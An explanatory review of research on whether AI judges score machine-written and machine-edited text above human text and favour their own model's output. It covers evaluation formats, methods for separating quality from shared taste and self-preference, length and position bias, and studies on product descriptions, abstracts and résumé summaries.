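# Do AI judges score machine-written and machine-edited text above human text, and do they favour their own style?

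## How AI judges score text, and three reasons machine text may win

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) used to assess text. It is given the text and instructions, such as the question the text should answer or the qualities to look for, and returns a score, a verdict or a choice between candidates. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human readers are slow and expensive, and because scores from strong models matched those of human raters fairly well in some early tests. Much of the text these judges assess today was written by other language models, or by people who had a model polish their draft, and in many experiments such text scores higher than text a person wrote alone. The higher scores could reflect a fault in the judges or better writing, and much of the research in this field tries to separate the two explanations.

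### The judge's task

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three evaluation formats. In direct assessment, the judge sees one text and gives it a number, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two texts and picks the better one. In rubric-based evaluation, it sees one text and a list of yes-or-no requirements ("the reply contains no commas"), and passes or fails the text on each. Some experimenters extend pairwise comparison to ranking more than two texts. For example, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave each judge eight answers to a medical question at once and asked it to rank them from best to worst.

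Judges may use a numeric scale differently, so one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, but one text must be listed first, and the order can sway the result. Pass/fail verdicts avoid both problems in theory, but they treat two texts that both pass as equal, even if one is much better. Order can also affect scoring with a rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that when a rubric lists possible scores, judges tend to favour options at particular places in the list.

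Developers use AI judges to compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They also use judges' scores as rewards in training, which pushes the new model towards the kind of output that scores highly. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on grading mathematical solutions, choices between pairs of texts are central to collecting preference data, while scores for single texts matter more for reward models, rubric-based grading and feedback to students. Training can pass a judge's unusual preferences on to the new model. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models get better at satisfying their own preferences without getting better at the task.

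Other judgements affect people directly. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes a process in which a job application that scores below a set threshold may go no further, before a human recruiter sees it. This describes automated decisions in general, not all of which involve language models. But Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, observe that language models are increasingly used on both sides of decisions, from hiring to content moderation, so one model may screen text that another wrote.

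AI is also used to review documents at large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a major AI conference, generated one AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review, all in less than a day. These reviews gave no scores or recommendations, and each paper also received at least two human reviews.

### Three kinds of text

Experiments on authorship give the judge up to three kinds of text: human-only text, which a person wrote without help; LLM-only text, which a model wrote alone; and human+LLM text, which a person drafted and a model rewrote. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared all three in a study of workplace emails and found that the rewritten drafts sometimes did best, which they call a hybrid advantage.

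There is a hybrid advantage only if human+LLM texts pass more often than both human-only and LLM-only texts. Suppose a judge passes 30% of human-only texts, 50% of LLM-only texts and 45% of human+LLM texts. Rewriting with an LLM improved the human drafts, but texts the LLM wrote from scratch passed more often, so there is no hybrid advantage. There would be one if the rewritten drafts passed 60% of the time.

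The strict reading matters because a simple preference for machine prose cannot easily produce a hybrid advantage. A person's draft rewritten by the model and a text the model wrote alone are both in the model's prose, so a judge that scored only the prose should rate them about the same. For the rewritten draft to score higher, the person must have contributed something the model would not have produced, or the mixture must happen to fit the judge's instructions better.

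### Better text, shared taste or self-preference

The simplest reason a machine text may win is that it is better. A model may describe a product more clearly than the seller did, or leave fewer gaps in an argument. If quality alone explains the win, the machine text will also score higher on an outside measure of quality. This measure, or quality anchor, can be a panel of human readers who do not know who wrote each text, a checkable answer, or a panel of other models.

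AI judges may also prefer machine prose in general, whichever model wrote it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for this shared preference. The study had models choose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, papers and films, and attributed the preference to them only where they chose the machine text more often than human readers did. If AI judges share this preference, they should favour machine text more than human readers do, even when they are unrelated to the model that wrote it.

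Self-preference is a narrower bias, in which a judge favours text from its own model more than quality and the shared taste explain. This extra favour should appear only when the judge and the writer are the same model. Family preference is a similar bias towards text from models that share the judge's developer or lineage.

A small table with invented figures shows where to look for each. Models A and B, from different developers, each describe a set of items that a person has also described. Each figure is the share of choices that went to the model's text over the person's.

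| Who chooses (invented figures) | Model A's text | Model B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 60% | 45% |
| Judge A | 85% | 60% |
| Judge B | 75% | 70% |

If the human panel's choices measure quality, A writes somewhat better than the people did and B slightly worse. Judges that responded only to quality would match the panel, picking A's text 60% of the time and B's 45%. But when each judge reads the other model's text, judge B picks A's 75% of the time and judge A picks B's 60%, both 15 points above the panel. Self-preference can't explain those 15 points, because neither judge is reading its own model's text, which leaves the shared preference as the explanation.

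Self-preference appears when the two judges' scores are compared down a column, because the text is the same and its quality cancels out. Each judge scores its own model's text 10 points higher than the other judge does: A's text gets 85% from judge A and 75% from judge B, while B's text gets 70% from judge B and 60% from judge A. Comparing scores along a row would hide judge B's self-preference, because judge B chooses A's text more often than its own model's text, but only because A writes better. Comparing judge A with the human panel alone would overstate self-preference, because the gap on A's text is 25 points and 15 of those go to any machine text. Some papers use "self-preference" for the whole gap.

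One column is not enough either. Judge A's 85 against judge B's 75 might just mean that judge A likes all machine text more. In that case, though, judge A would also be ahead in the other column, and there it is behind. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, turns this reasoning into an equation for a table with any number of models:

share = overall average + writer effect + judge effect + γ (own-model cells only) + noise

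The writer effect is whatever makes one model's text appeal to every judge, the judge effect is a judge's general lean towards machine text, and γ is the extra share a judge gives its own model's text. In a full table, the best-fitting γ is the average of the own-model cells minus the average of the rest. For the invented figures, that is (85 + 70)/2 − (75 + 60)/2 = 10 points. The equation does not separate good writing from shared taste, since both raise a text's share with every AI judge, so the human row or some other anchor is still needed to tell them apart.

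The same logic applies to the other formats. Ansari and colleagues take the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank it fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the difference is two places. They also count how often a model ranks its own answer above a competitor's, but caution that this win rate mixes quality with bias because the competing answers differ.

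For pass/fail rubrics, Pombal and colleagues count how often a judge passes text that should fail. A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own model's failures and 12% of every other model's is lenient rather than biased toward its own text. They therefore divide the judge's error rate on its own text by its error rate on text from unrelated models, and a result of 1 means no self-preference. They leave models from the judge's own family out of the comparison group because a family preference would raise the denominator and hide part of the effect.

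What these results can establish depends on the standard of quality, and human readers are an imperfect standard. If people and models equally overrated fluent, empty prose, a comparison like the one above would count that prose as good. If people were tired of machine style and marked it down even where the content was good, the comparison would overstate the judges' shared preference for it. Using a checkable answer as the standard avoids both problems, but emails and product descriptions rarely have one.

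### Perplexity

Shared preference and self-preference are different patterns in the results, but both may arise because judges favour text that is familiar to them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it (strictly, to each token, which may be a piece of a word). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If every word had probability 1/4, perplexity would be 4, the same as if there were four equally likely words at every step. A text whose words alternated between probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would also have a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity means that the model gave the words high probabilities on average, so the text counts as familiar.

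Human and machine text can differ widely in perplexity. Nguyen and colleagues measured the perplexity of emails under one Qwen 3 model. It was 38.96 for curt, informal emails written by people, 2.45 for machine-written emails in the same style, and 16.18 for other human emails.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared the choices of AI judges with human choices on pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, whether or not their own model had written it. If that is the mechanism, a judge will favour its own model's text most, because that text is the most familiar to it, and will favour other models' text more the closer it is to the judge's own style. The own-model cells and the cross cells of the invented table would then both reflect the same preference, at different strengths.

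### Length and order

Two other biases in AI judges are unrelated to authorship but can look like a preference for machine text, or hide one. Length bias is a tendency to favour longer text regardless of content. Models often write at length, so without a word limit, a judge with this bias would seem to prefer machine text. Laurito and colleagues had to limit the word count of machine-written abstracts, which were otherwise two or three times as long as the human ones.

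The size of the bias towards longer text varies widely between studies. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since a longer summary can hold more of the article. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won only 57% of decided pairs. Ansari and colleagues cite a stronger case from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions.

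By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges. The correlation between length difference and verdict stayed below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 in Zarei and colleagues' study before they controlled length. Norman and colleagues used a benchmark of chatbot answers and a single set of judging instructions, so their result may not carry over to summaries or emails. Still, their result makes it unsafe to assume that length explains a win for machine text in any particular study.

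Position bias is a tendency to choose a text because of its place in the list. The standard test is to show each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count how often the judge picks the same place both times. In Zarei and colleagues' length-controlled comparisons, where the judge had to name a winner, the steadiest judge did this on 24% of pairs and the least steady on 53%. Judges usually favoured the place next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

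A model's preference for the first or second text can also vary widely between tasks. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 made 795 choices that plainly followed the order of the texts, and 794 of them went to the second. On the chatbot answers of Norman and colleagues, the same model was only about 4 percentage points away from an even split between first and second place. Repeating the test in the same order will not reveal this bias, because a judge that always picks the first text will give the same result each time.

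According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. A person's draft and a light machine edit of it will often be close in quality.

Swapping the order stops position bias from favouring either author on average, but the bias still pulls every result towards 50%. In a hypothetical example from Laurito and colleagues, position decides 80% of a judge's choices, and the model text wins 90% of the rest. Over both orders, the choices that position decides split evenly between the two texts, so the observed share for the model text is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. A reader who sees 58% would infer a mild preference, although the judge chose the model text 90% of the time when the content decided.

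The compression can also distort comparisons between judges, because position affects some judges more than others. In the invented table, judge A chose its own model's text 85% of the time. If position had decided 60% of those choices, the observed share would have been 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 64%. That is below judge B's 75% for the same text, so judge A's self-preference would have looked like a bias against its own model. If the records show which position the judge chose, researchers can set aside the pairs on which the verdict followed the order, as Żatuchin did, and compute the share only from pairs on which the judge chose the same text in both orders.

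## Choosing between a human and a machine description of the same thing

Laurito and colleagues modelled their study of AI–AI bias on experiments about discrimination in hiring. In a classic example from 2007, Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers identical job applications, some under a Swedish-sounding name and some under an Arab-sounding one, so any difference in the employers' responses had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues kept the item on offer the same and changed who described it. An AI judge saw two descriptions of one product, one by a person and one by a language model, and chose which product to recommend. The prompt did not include who had written each description, so the judge could rely only on the text. Xu and colleagues later studied the same question in hiring, using résumés.

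The parallel with the hiring experiments is inexact because changing the author of a product description changes every sentence, possibly for the better, and not just the name at the top of a job application. Laurito and colleagues therefore gave people the same choices, and their case for bias rests on comparing people's choices with those of the AI judges.

### The texts and the judges

The human texts were 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific paper abstracts and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Only 93 of the papers appear in the recorded runs, according to Żatuchin, who rebuilt the results from the public data. Five models each wrote a competing text for every item: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and three models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

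The models worked from different material for each type of text. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features with no sales language, and each model wrote its description from the title and that list, without seeing the human prose. For abstracts, each model read the whole paper with its abstract removed. For films, each model received only the title and year and had to recall the plot from its training. Films are therefore the least controlled comparison, because the machine and human summaries could differ in content as well as style.

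The same five models then acted as judges. Each compared the human texts with every model's texts, including its own, with each pair shown in both orders. This gave 25 pairings of writer and judge for each kind of item. The judges answered in their own words, and a second query extracted each choice. The researchers excluded answers with no clear choice, which left 21,828 valid choices by Żatuchin's count.

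### Asking for a product, not for prose

Laurito and colleagues included two of the prompts in a 2024 draft of the study. In the product prompt, they asked the judge what it would recommend to a client who wanted a decision, "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". In the prompt for abstracts, they asked which of two papers to include in a literature review that had room for only one. For films, the judge had to recommend one to buy.

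The judges had to choose a product from two descriptions of the same one, so nothing about the product itself favoured either. If the task had been to choose the better description, a judge could reasonably have picked the machine's because it was clearer. A judge that keeps choosing the machine-described product has a fault as a shopping assistant. It is either treating the style of an advertisement as evidence about the goods, which Laurito and colleagues call a halo effect, or preferring machine-written text whatever the task.

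The reasoning is weaker for abstracts. An abstract is part of the paper, and its style is a sample of the paper's style, as the 2024 draft acknowledged. A judge that prefers a paper for its well-written abstract may be making a reasonable inference about the rest of the paper.

Offering the same item twice also has a drawback, because a very slight preference can decide every choice when the options are equal. The results measure how often a judge follows its preference, but not how much it would give up to do so. A judge could choose the machine-described product nine times out of ten in this experiment and still switch to a rival product that was one cent cheaper.

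### What people and models chose

The only machine texts the human judges saw were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so only those two models have a human baseline. Each figure in the table is the share of choices that went to the machine text, and the AI figures are averages over the AI judges.

| Writer and item | People | AI judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4, abstracts | 61% | 78% | 17 |
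| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, abstracts | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

A high AI rate could reflect better writing, so Laurito and colleagues count only the gap between the two columns as bias. They treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on how far real quality could explain the choices, because people should also respond to any legitimate sign of a better product in machine prose.

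This argument is strong for products because people and models had opposite preferences. People mostly passed over GPT-4's descriptions, while the models almost always chose them. Żatuchin's figures show that all five models chose GPT-4's product text between 77% and 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. The smallest gap between any judge and the human figure was 26 points. Żatuchin detected no extra preference for text from a judge's own model.

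People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, but less often than the AI judge did (61% against 78%). This gap could arise without bias if the AI judge were better at telling which abstract is better. Suppose GPT-4's abstract is the better one in 80% of pairs. A judge that could always tell would choose it 80% of the time. A reader who could tell in a third of the pairs and guessed in the rest would choose it (1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 50%) = 60% of the time. Both figures are close to the observed rates. The same explanation doesn't work for the product results, where people chose the machine text only 36% of the time. If the machine text were better in most pairs, guessing would pull a reader's rate down towards 50% but not below it.

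The evidence is weakest for films. The gap is 12 points on GPT-4's summaries, where both groups of judges again lean towards the machine's version, and there is no gap on GPT-3.5's.

### How much the human baseline can bear

The human figures come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, recruited through an online job board. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary and its findings not definitive. With so few people, one assistant who switched from always choosing the human text to always choosing the machine text would move the average by 17 points, if all six judged the same number of pairs. That is as much as the whole gap on GPT-4's abstracts. More than three of the six would have to switch to close the gap on GPT-4's products. So the product result could hold even if the panel was fairly unrepresentative, but the other two results probably could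 not.

The human assistants could also answer that they had no preference, while the prompts pressed the models to choose. If those answers count in the human total, the human rates are lower than they would have been under a forced choice. This again matters more where the gaps are small. On GPT-4's products, people would have had to declare no preference about 60% of the time for their remaining answers to match the models' 89%.

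Research assistants are also not buyers, and their stated preferences may differ from what they would pay for. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with customers of a large cross-border retailer. In December 2023 the retailer divided 4.8 million shoppers into two groups. One saw the ordinary human-written product descriptions, and the other saw machine-written ones as well. Sales rose by roughly 2–3% in the second group, and the researchers found no sign of more returns or worse ratings.

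This need not conflict with the assistants' dislike of machine listings, because the retailer added machine text and did not replace human text with it. Nearly half of the products it sold itself started with little or no written description, so many shoppers may have responded to having any description at all. The experiment shows that machine descriptions do not put buyers off in general, but it did not test how buyers would choose between two full descriptions side by side.

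A harder objection is that people may be the wrong standard. In their 2024 draft, Laurito and colleagues allowed that models may be "superhuman" shoppers, able to detect real signs of quality that people miss. It is hard to see what those signs would be for products. Both texts describe the same item, and the machine's list of facts came from the human listing, so the machine text should contain little extra information unless the model made it up. A model might still favour a text for something the assistants overlooked, such as a clearer order, but people would have to have missed this and mostly chosen the other text. The objection is much more plausible for abstracts, because a careful reader could find one abstract truer to its paper than another.

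Even if the gap on products is a bias, its source is uncertain. Laurito and colleagues point out that human texts sometimes carry signs of the writer's background, such as class or nationality, and language models are known to discriminate against people based on such signs. Machine text has fewer of them, so some of the apparent preference for it could be prejudice against the human writers' backgrounds. The researchers think this prejudice and a preference for machine text itself probably both contribute, but the experiment cannot separate them.

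### Order, unclear answers and prompts

The order of the options influenced the AI judges' choices. Llama 3.1 chose the first-listed product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first-listed film equally often. In the 27 runs whose records allow a check, Żatuchin found that order decided the verdict on a median of 40% of items. This pulled the AI rates towards 50%, so the judges' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions is probably stronger than the reported 89%.

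Dropping unclear answers had a less predictable effect. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three separate runs, and the machine text's share was 54%, 66% and 70%. The number of unclear answers rose with it, from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500. The published figure is 70%. Using 54% instead would lower the five-judge average for those films by about 3 points, a noticeable part of a 12-point gap.

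The final results also come from one writing prompt and one choosing prompt for each kind of item, with one text per model and item. Laurito and colleagues tried several writing prompts during the study but kept the choosing prompt fixed, and they suggest varying it in future work. A different instruction to the judge, such as ignoring how an advertisement is written, might have produced a different gap.

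### Yu's letter and the reply

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the study, Yu (2025) called the central claim compelling but questioned how to interpret it. Yu doubted the comparison with discrimination, among other things, because the judges never learned who wrote each text. They may have responded to surface features of style that current models happen to favour, without recognising an AI author.

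Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) largely accepted this description in *Reply to Yu et al*. They had proposed discrimination as a useful way to think about the design and its consequences, and were willing to call the effect a halo around AI style. In their view, the judge still mistakenly treats the style of the prose as evidence about the goods, which puts people who write without a model at a disadvantage.

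Experiments with authorship labels support the stylistic reading. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes a study by Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals, who asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a given style. Both groups favoured the text they believed a person had written. Models that recognised who wrote each text in Laurito and colleagues' experiment might therefore have favoured the human one.

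Yu also suspected real differences in quality. Models write fluently and concisely, and amateur or crowdsourced human texts may look unpolished beside theirs even when the substance is equal. Kulveit and colleagues replied that experts typically write two of the three kinds of text they used, since sellers often hire professionals to write listings and academics take great care over abstracts. That is true of such texts in general at most, and doesn't show that these particular listings were good. A better answer is that the human assistants preferred the human listings, so poor writing is unlikely to explain why the models did not. The assistants did not prefer the human abstracts or film summaries to GPT-4's, so Yu's objection is still largely unanswered for those texts.

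The remaining disagreement was about what counts as a fault. Yu argued that if training teaches models what effective communication looks like, their preferences may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. Kulveit and colleagues answered that "effective" means little without specifying the audience. If the audience is other AI systems, they argued, the result shows that models are better than people at communicating with models, which is the risk they had set out to study.

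They had warned in the original article of a "gate tax", meaning that if AI assistants screen offers, people may have to pay for a model's help with their writing just to compete. Yu thought it unclear whether the remedy was to correct the judges or give more people access to such help. Wider access would help sellers, but not a buyer whose assistant still mistakes polished style for a good product.

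### Newer models

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. It used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shoppers in a mock online store. Results from one version of a model may not hold for the next. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choice of products changed substantially, and it went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top.

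In each trial, an AI shopper saw eight real Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as toothpaste or office lamps, and bought one. After 200 trials, Allouah and colleagues picked a product that had made some sales and had a second model rewrite its description. They then reran the 200 trials with everything else unchanged, including page layouts, prices and ratings. The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and shopper. In a few, it was very large, such as a 23.6-point gain for one phone cover with Gemini.

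These gains look modest beside the 89% in the earlier experiment, but here the products themselves differed, and the description was only one of the reasons to buy. For a product that a shopper chose 10% of the time, a customer rating 0.1 stars higher raised the figure to between 15% and 20%. A strong preference between two descriptions of the same thing may therefore change few purchases in a market where other differences matter.

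However, the mock store does not isolate the effect of authorship. Allouah and colleagues told the rewriting model to appeal to the AI shopper and gave it the competitors' sales figures, so some of the gain may come from deliberate targeting. The original listings came from Amazon, and either a person or a model may have written them. No people chose among the same listings, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from better descriptions and how much from a preference that only the models have.

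## Résumé summaries under AI screening

Laurito and colleagues had AI judges choose products, papers and films, while Xu and colleagues had them choose job candidates, where a preference for machine prose could lose someone an interview. The judges in Xu and colleagues' study preferred machine text by a wide margin, which the researchers call self-preference. The margin is hard to dispute, but in the main comparison each judge compared human text only with its own model's text. The result could therefore also come from a general preference for machine text, or from the machine summaries being better.

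### Two summaries of one candidate

The human texts came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. Job seekers wrote them before language models came into wide use, so they are reliably human-only. Xu and colleagues dropped résumés with no usable summary, which left 2,245 across 24 occupational categories.

Only the executive summary, a short paragraph in which candidates describe their experience and goals, changed in each résumé. Nine models each read the résumé without this paragraph and wrote a replacement. Jobs, dates and qualifications stayed the same, because a model that rewrote them might have invented some. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral 7B, and three Llama models with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size).

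The same nine models then acted as judges. Each was given two "candidate resumes" and had to choose the stronger one, answering only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared only once, in random order, so it is impossible to tell which choices were due to position.

Despite the wording of the prompt, the judges saw only the two summaries. Xu and colleagues left out the rest of the résumé because it was the same for both versions. The omission matters because the instructions told the judges to consider "relevance, skills, and experience", not just which paragraph was better written, and the summaries were their only evidence of these. In one example, the person's own summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version lists a degree from Ohio State, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A recruiter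 with only those two paragraphs would have good reason to choose the second, because it gives much more information about the same candidate.

Xu and colleagues only partly controlled for length. They told the models to write between 30 and 80 words, close to the range of the middle half of the human summaries, which was 32 to 84. But they did not trim the human summaries, the longest of which had 1,216 words, so the two texts in a pair often differed in length even though the two groups were roughly similar.

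### Two measures of bias

Xu and colleagues borrowed two measures from research on fairness in algorithms. Statistical parity compares how often the judge chooses each kind of text:

parity gap = P(chosen | own text) − P(chosen | other text)

Each pair contains one text of each kind, so a judge that picks its own text with probability p has a gap of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The gap is zero for a judge with no preference, and also for one that always picks the text in the same position, because the order is random.

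A parity gap can come from quality, as Xu and colleagues point out. Their second measure, equal opportunity, makes the same comparison only among texts that an outside standard rates as the better of their pair:

equal-opportunity gap = P(chosen | own text, rated better) − P(chosen | other text, rated better)

Suppose human readers compare 100 pairs of summaries and prefer the model's in 60 and the person's in 40. A judge that always agreed with them would have a parity gap of 20 points, but its equal-opportunity gap would be zero because it would pick the summary readers preferred 100% of the time, whoever wrote it. Suppose instead that the judge picks the model's summary in 57 of the 60 pairs where readers preferred it, but picks the person's in only 8 of the 40 where readers preferred that one. Its equal-opportunity gap is then 95% − 20% = 75 points.

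The equal-opportunity gap is a reliable measure of bias only if the readers' choices are a good standard of quality. If the readers had chosen at random, the judge would pick its own text equally often in both groups of pairs, and the equal-opportunity gap would equal the parity gap. Careless ratings can therefore make a judge look biased when it is better than the readers at assessing quality.

Xu and colleagues used two standards. One was a statistical adjustment for style, which predicts the judge's choice from who wrote each summary and how the two differ in measurable features:

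log-odds of choosing own text = β + weighted differences in features

The features include length, long words, pronouns, emotional tone and the balance of verbs and adjectives. Two other scores measure how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé, which should capture some of the difference in information. If two summaries match on every feature, the predicted choice depends only on β. For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, or odds of about 10 to 1, so GPT-4o would choose its own text about 91% of the time and the person's 9%. This 82-point difference is the highest figure in the paper's headline range.

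The other standard was a panel of 18 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The study made six comparisons, three between a model and human writers and three between two models, and assigned three people to each. Each person saw 30 pairs of summaries in random order, without knowing who had written them. They rated both summaries on qualities such as clarity and fluency, then chose the better one. They had a link to the full résumé and were asked which summary represented it more effectively. The AI judges did not have the full résumé and were asked instead which candidate was stronger.

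### A model's text against a person's

Before adjusting for style, eight of the nine judges favoured their own summaries, with parity gaps from 26 to 98 points. The table gives the gaps after this adjustment, calculated from the published values of β. The last column is for a second version of the experiment, in which the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one.

| Judge | New summary | Polished human summary |
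|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The first six judges make up the range of 67% to 82% in the paper's current abstract. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?*, gave 68% to 88%. Both ranges are gaps, in percentage points, between how often a judge chose its own text and how often it chose the other text. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) restates the current range as the share of the time that judges chose their own text, but that share was 83% to 91%. Xu and colleagues' wording can also mislead, because they describe such a gap as a judge being that many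 per cent "more likely" to choose its own text. A judge that chose its own text 91% of the time and the other text 9% of the time was about ten times as likely to choose its own.

The adjustment for style could remove too little or too much. Word counts don't capture the typing errors and clumsy sentences in the human summaries. One bank teller wanted "more hands on experience within the chosen work". If models write more cleanly in ways the features don't measure, the remaining gap partly reflects a legitimate preference for quality. But if a judge favours its own text because of its style, adjusting for style removes part of the bias the researchers were trying to measure.

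The human panel gives some evidence that quality alone doesn't explain why AI judges prefer their own summaries. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each consistently chose its own summary over the human-written one, even where the annotators preferred the human-written one. But the panel made at most 90 choices per comparison, and it saw the full résumé, which the AI judges did not. An annotator could therefore reject a machine summary for overstating someone's experience, while the judges couldn't detect the overstatement.

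Even if the whole gap were bias, GPT-4o might be favouring machine-written text in general rather than its own. Xu and colleagues did not have GPT-4o compare a person's summary with DeepSeek's, so it might have favoured DeepSeek's just as strongly. In Żatuchin's work on products, the judges did read other models' text, and Żatuchin detected no extra preference for text from a judge's own model.

The gap is much larger for the large models than for the small ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to features that resemble their own output. But each model judged summaries it had written itself, so the larger models were also judging the work of a more capable writer. The smallest models' choices may also have depended little on content. Llama 3.2 1B chose its own text about as often as the person's, as it would if it chose by position.

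### Polishing the human summary

In the second version of the experiment, Xu and colleagues gave each model the human summary and told it to improve the wording while keeping every claim, adding nothing, and staying close to the original length. The resulting human+LLM text competed against the human-only original. This version is closer to how many applicants use these tools, and it removes much of the difference in information between the competing summaries.

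All six of the larger judges still preferred their own model's version, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4o's adjusted gap fell from 82 points to 49, so it would choose its own polished version about 74% of the time. GPT-4-turbo's gap barely changed. Without the adjustment, the gap still exceeded 90 points for some models. Extra facts from the résumé therefore cannot explain all of the preference in the main experiment, though they may well explain some of it.

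The models did not always follow their instructions. In the example Xu and colleagues print, Llama 3.3 70B changed "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction" to a claim of delivering "exceptional customer satisfaction". Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o changed the text much less. They also have the smallest gaps of the six larger judges in the polished condition, while Llama has the largest. One example is weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent with judges rewarding stronger claims as well as smoother prose.

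No judge compared a polished summary with one a model had written from scratch, so the experiment cannot show a hybrid advantage.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, also varied presentation while holding qualifications fixed. They created 102 synthetic candidates and wrote each résumé in five forms, including one polished in the style of an AI tool. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or added a skill. Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared candidates by those scores. When both candidates' résumés changed form in the same way, the result of the comparison changed in 29% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. These changes include ties that became narrow leads, so not every one put the weaker candidate ahead. Because both résumés always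 changed together, the test shows that presentation affects these models' scores, but not whether a candidate gains from being the only one with polished prose.

### Models judging each other's summaries

Separating self-preference from a general preference for machine text requires having the judge choose between two machine texts. Xu and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure in the table is the number of points by which the judge favoured its own text over the other model's. A negative figure means it favoured the other model's text.

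| Judge | Rival | New, raw | New, adjusted | Polished, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 16 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 5 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 2 | −3 | 33 |

The rows are most informative when compared in pairs. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own new summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's, by 39 points. Since both judges favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries, the 28-point gap is not clear evidence of self-preference.

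With the polished summaries, too, both models preferred Llama's versions to GPT-4o's, Llama by 33 points and GPT-4o by 25. Xu and colleagues describe Llama's preference as substantial self-preference, but only the 8-point difference between the two models is left for self-preference to explain.

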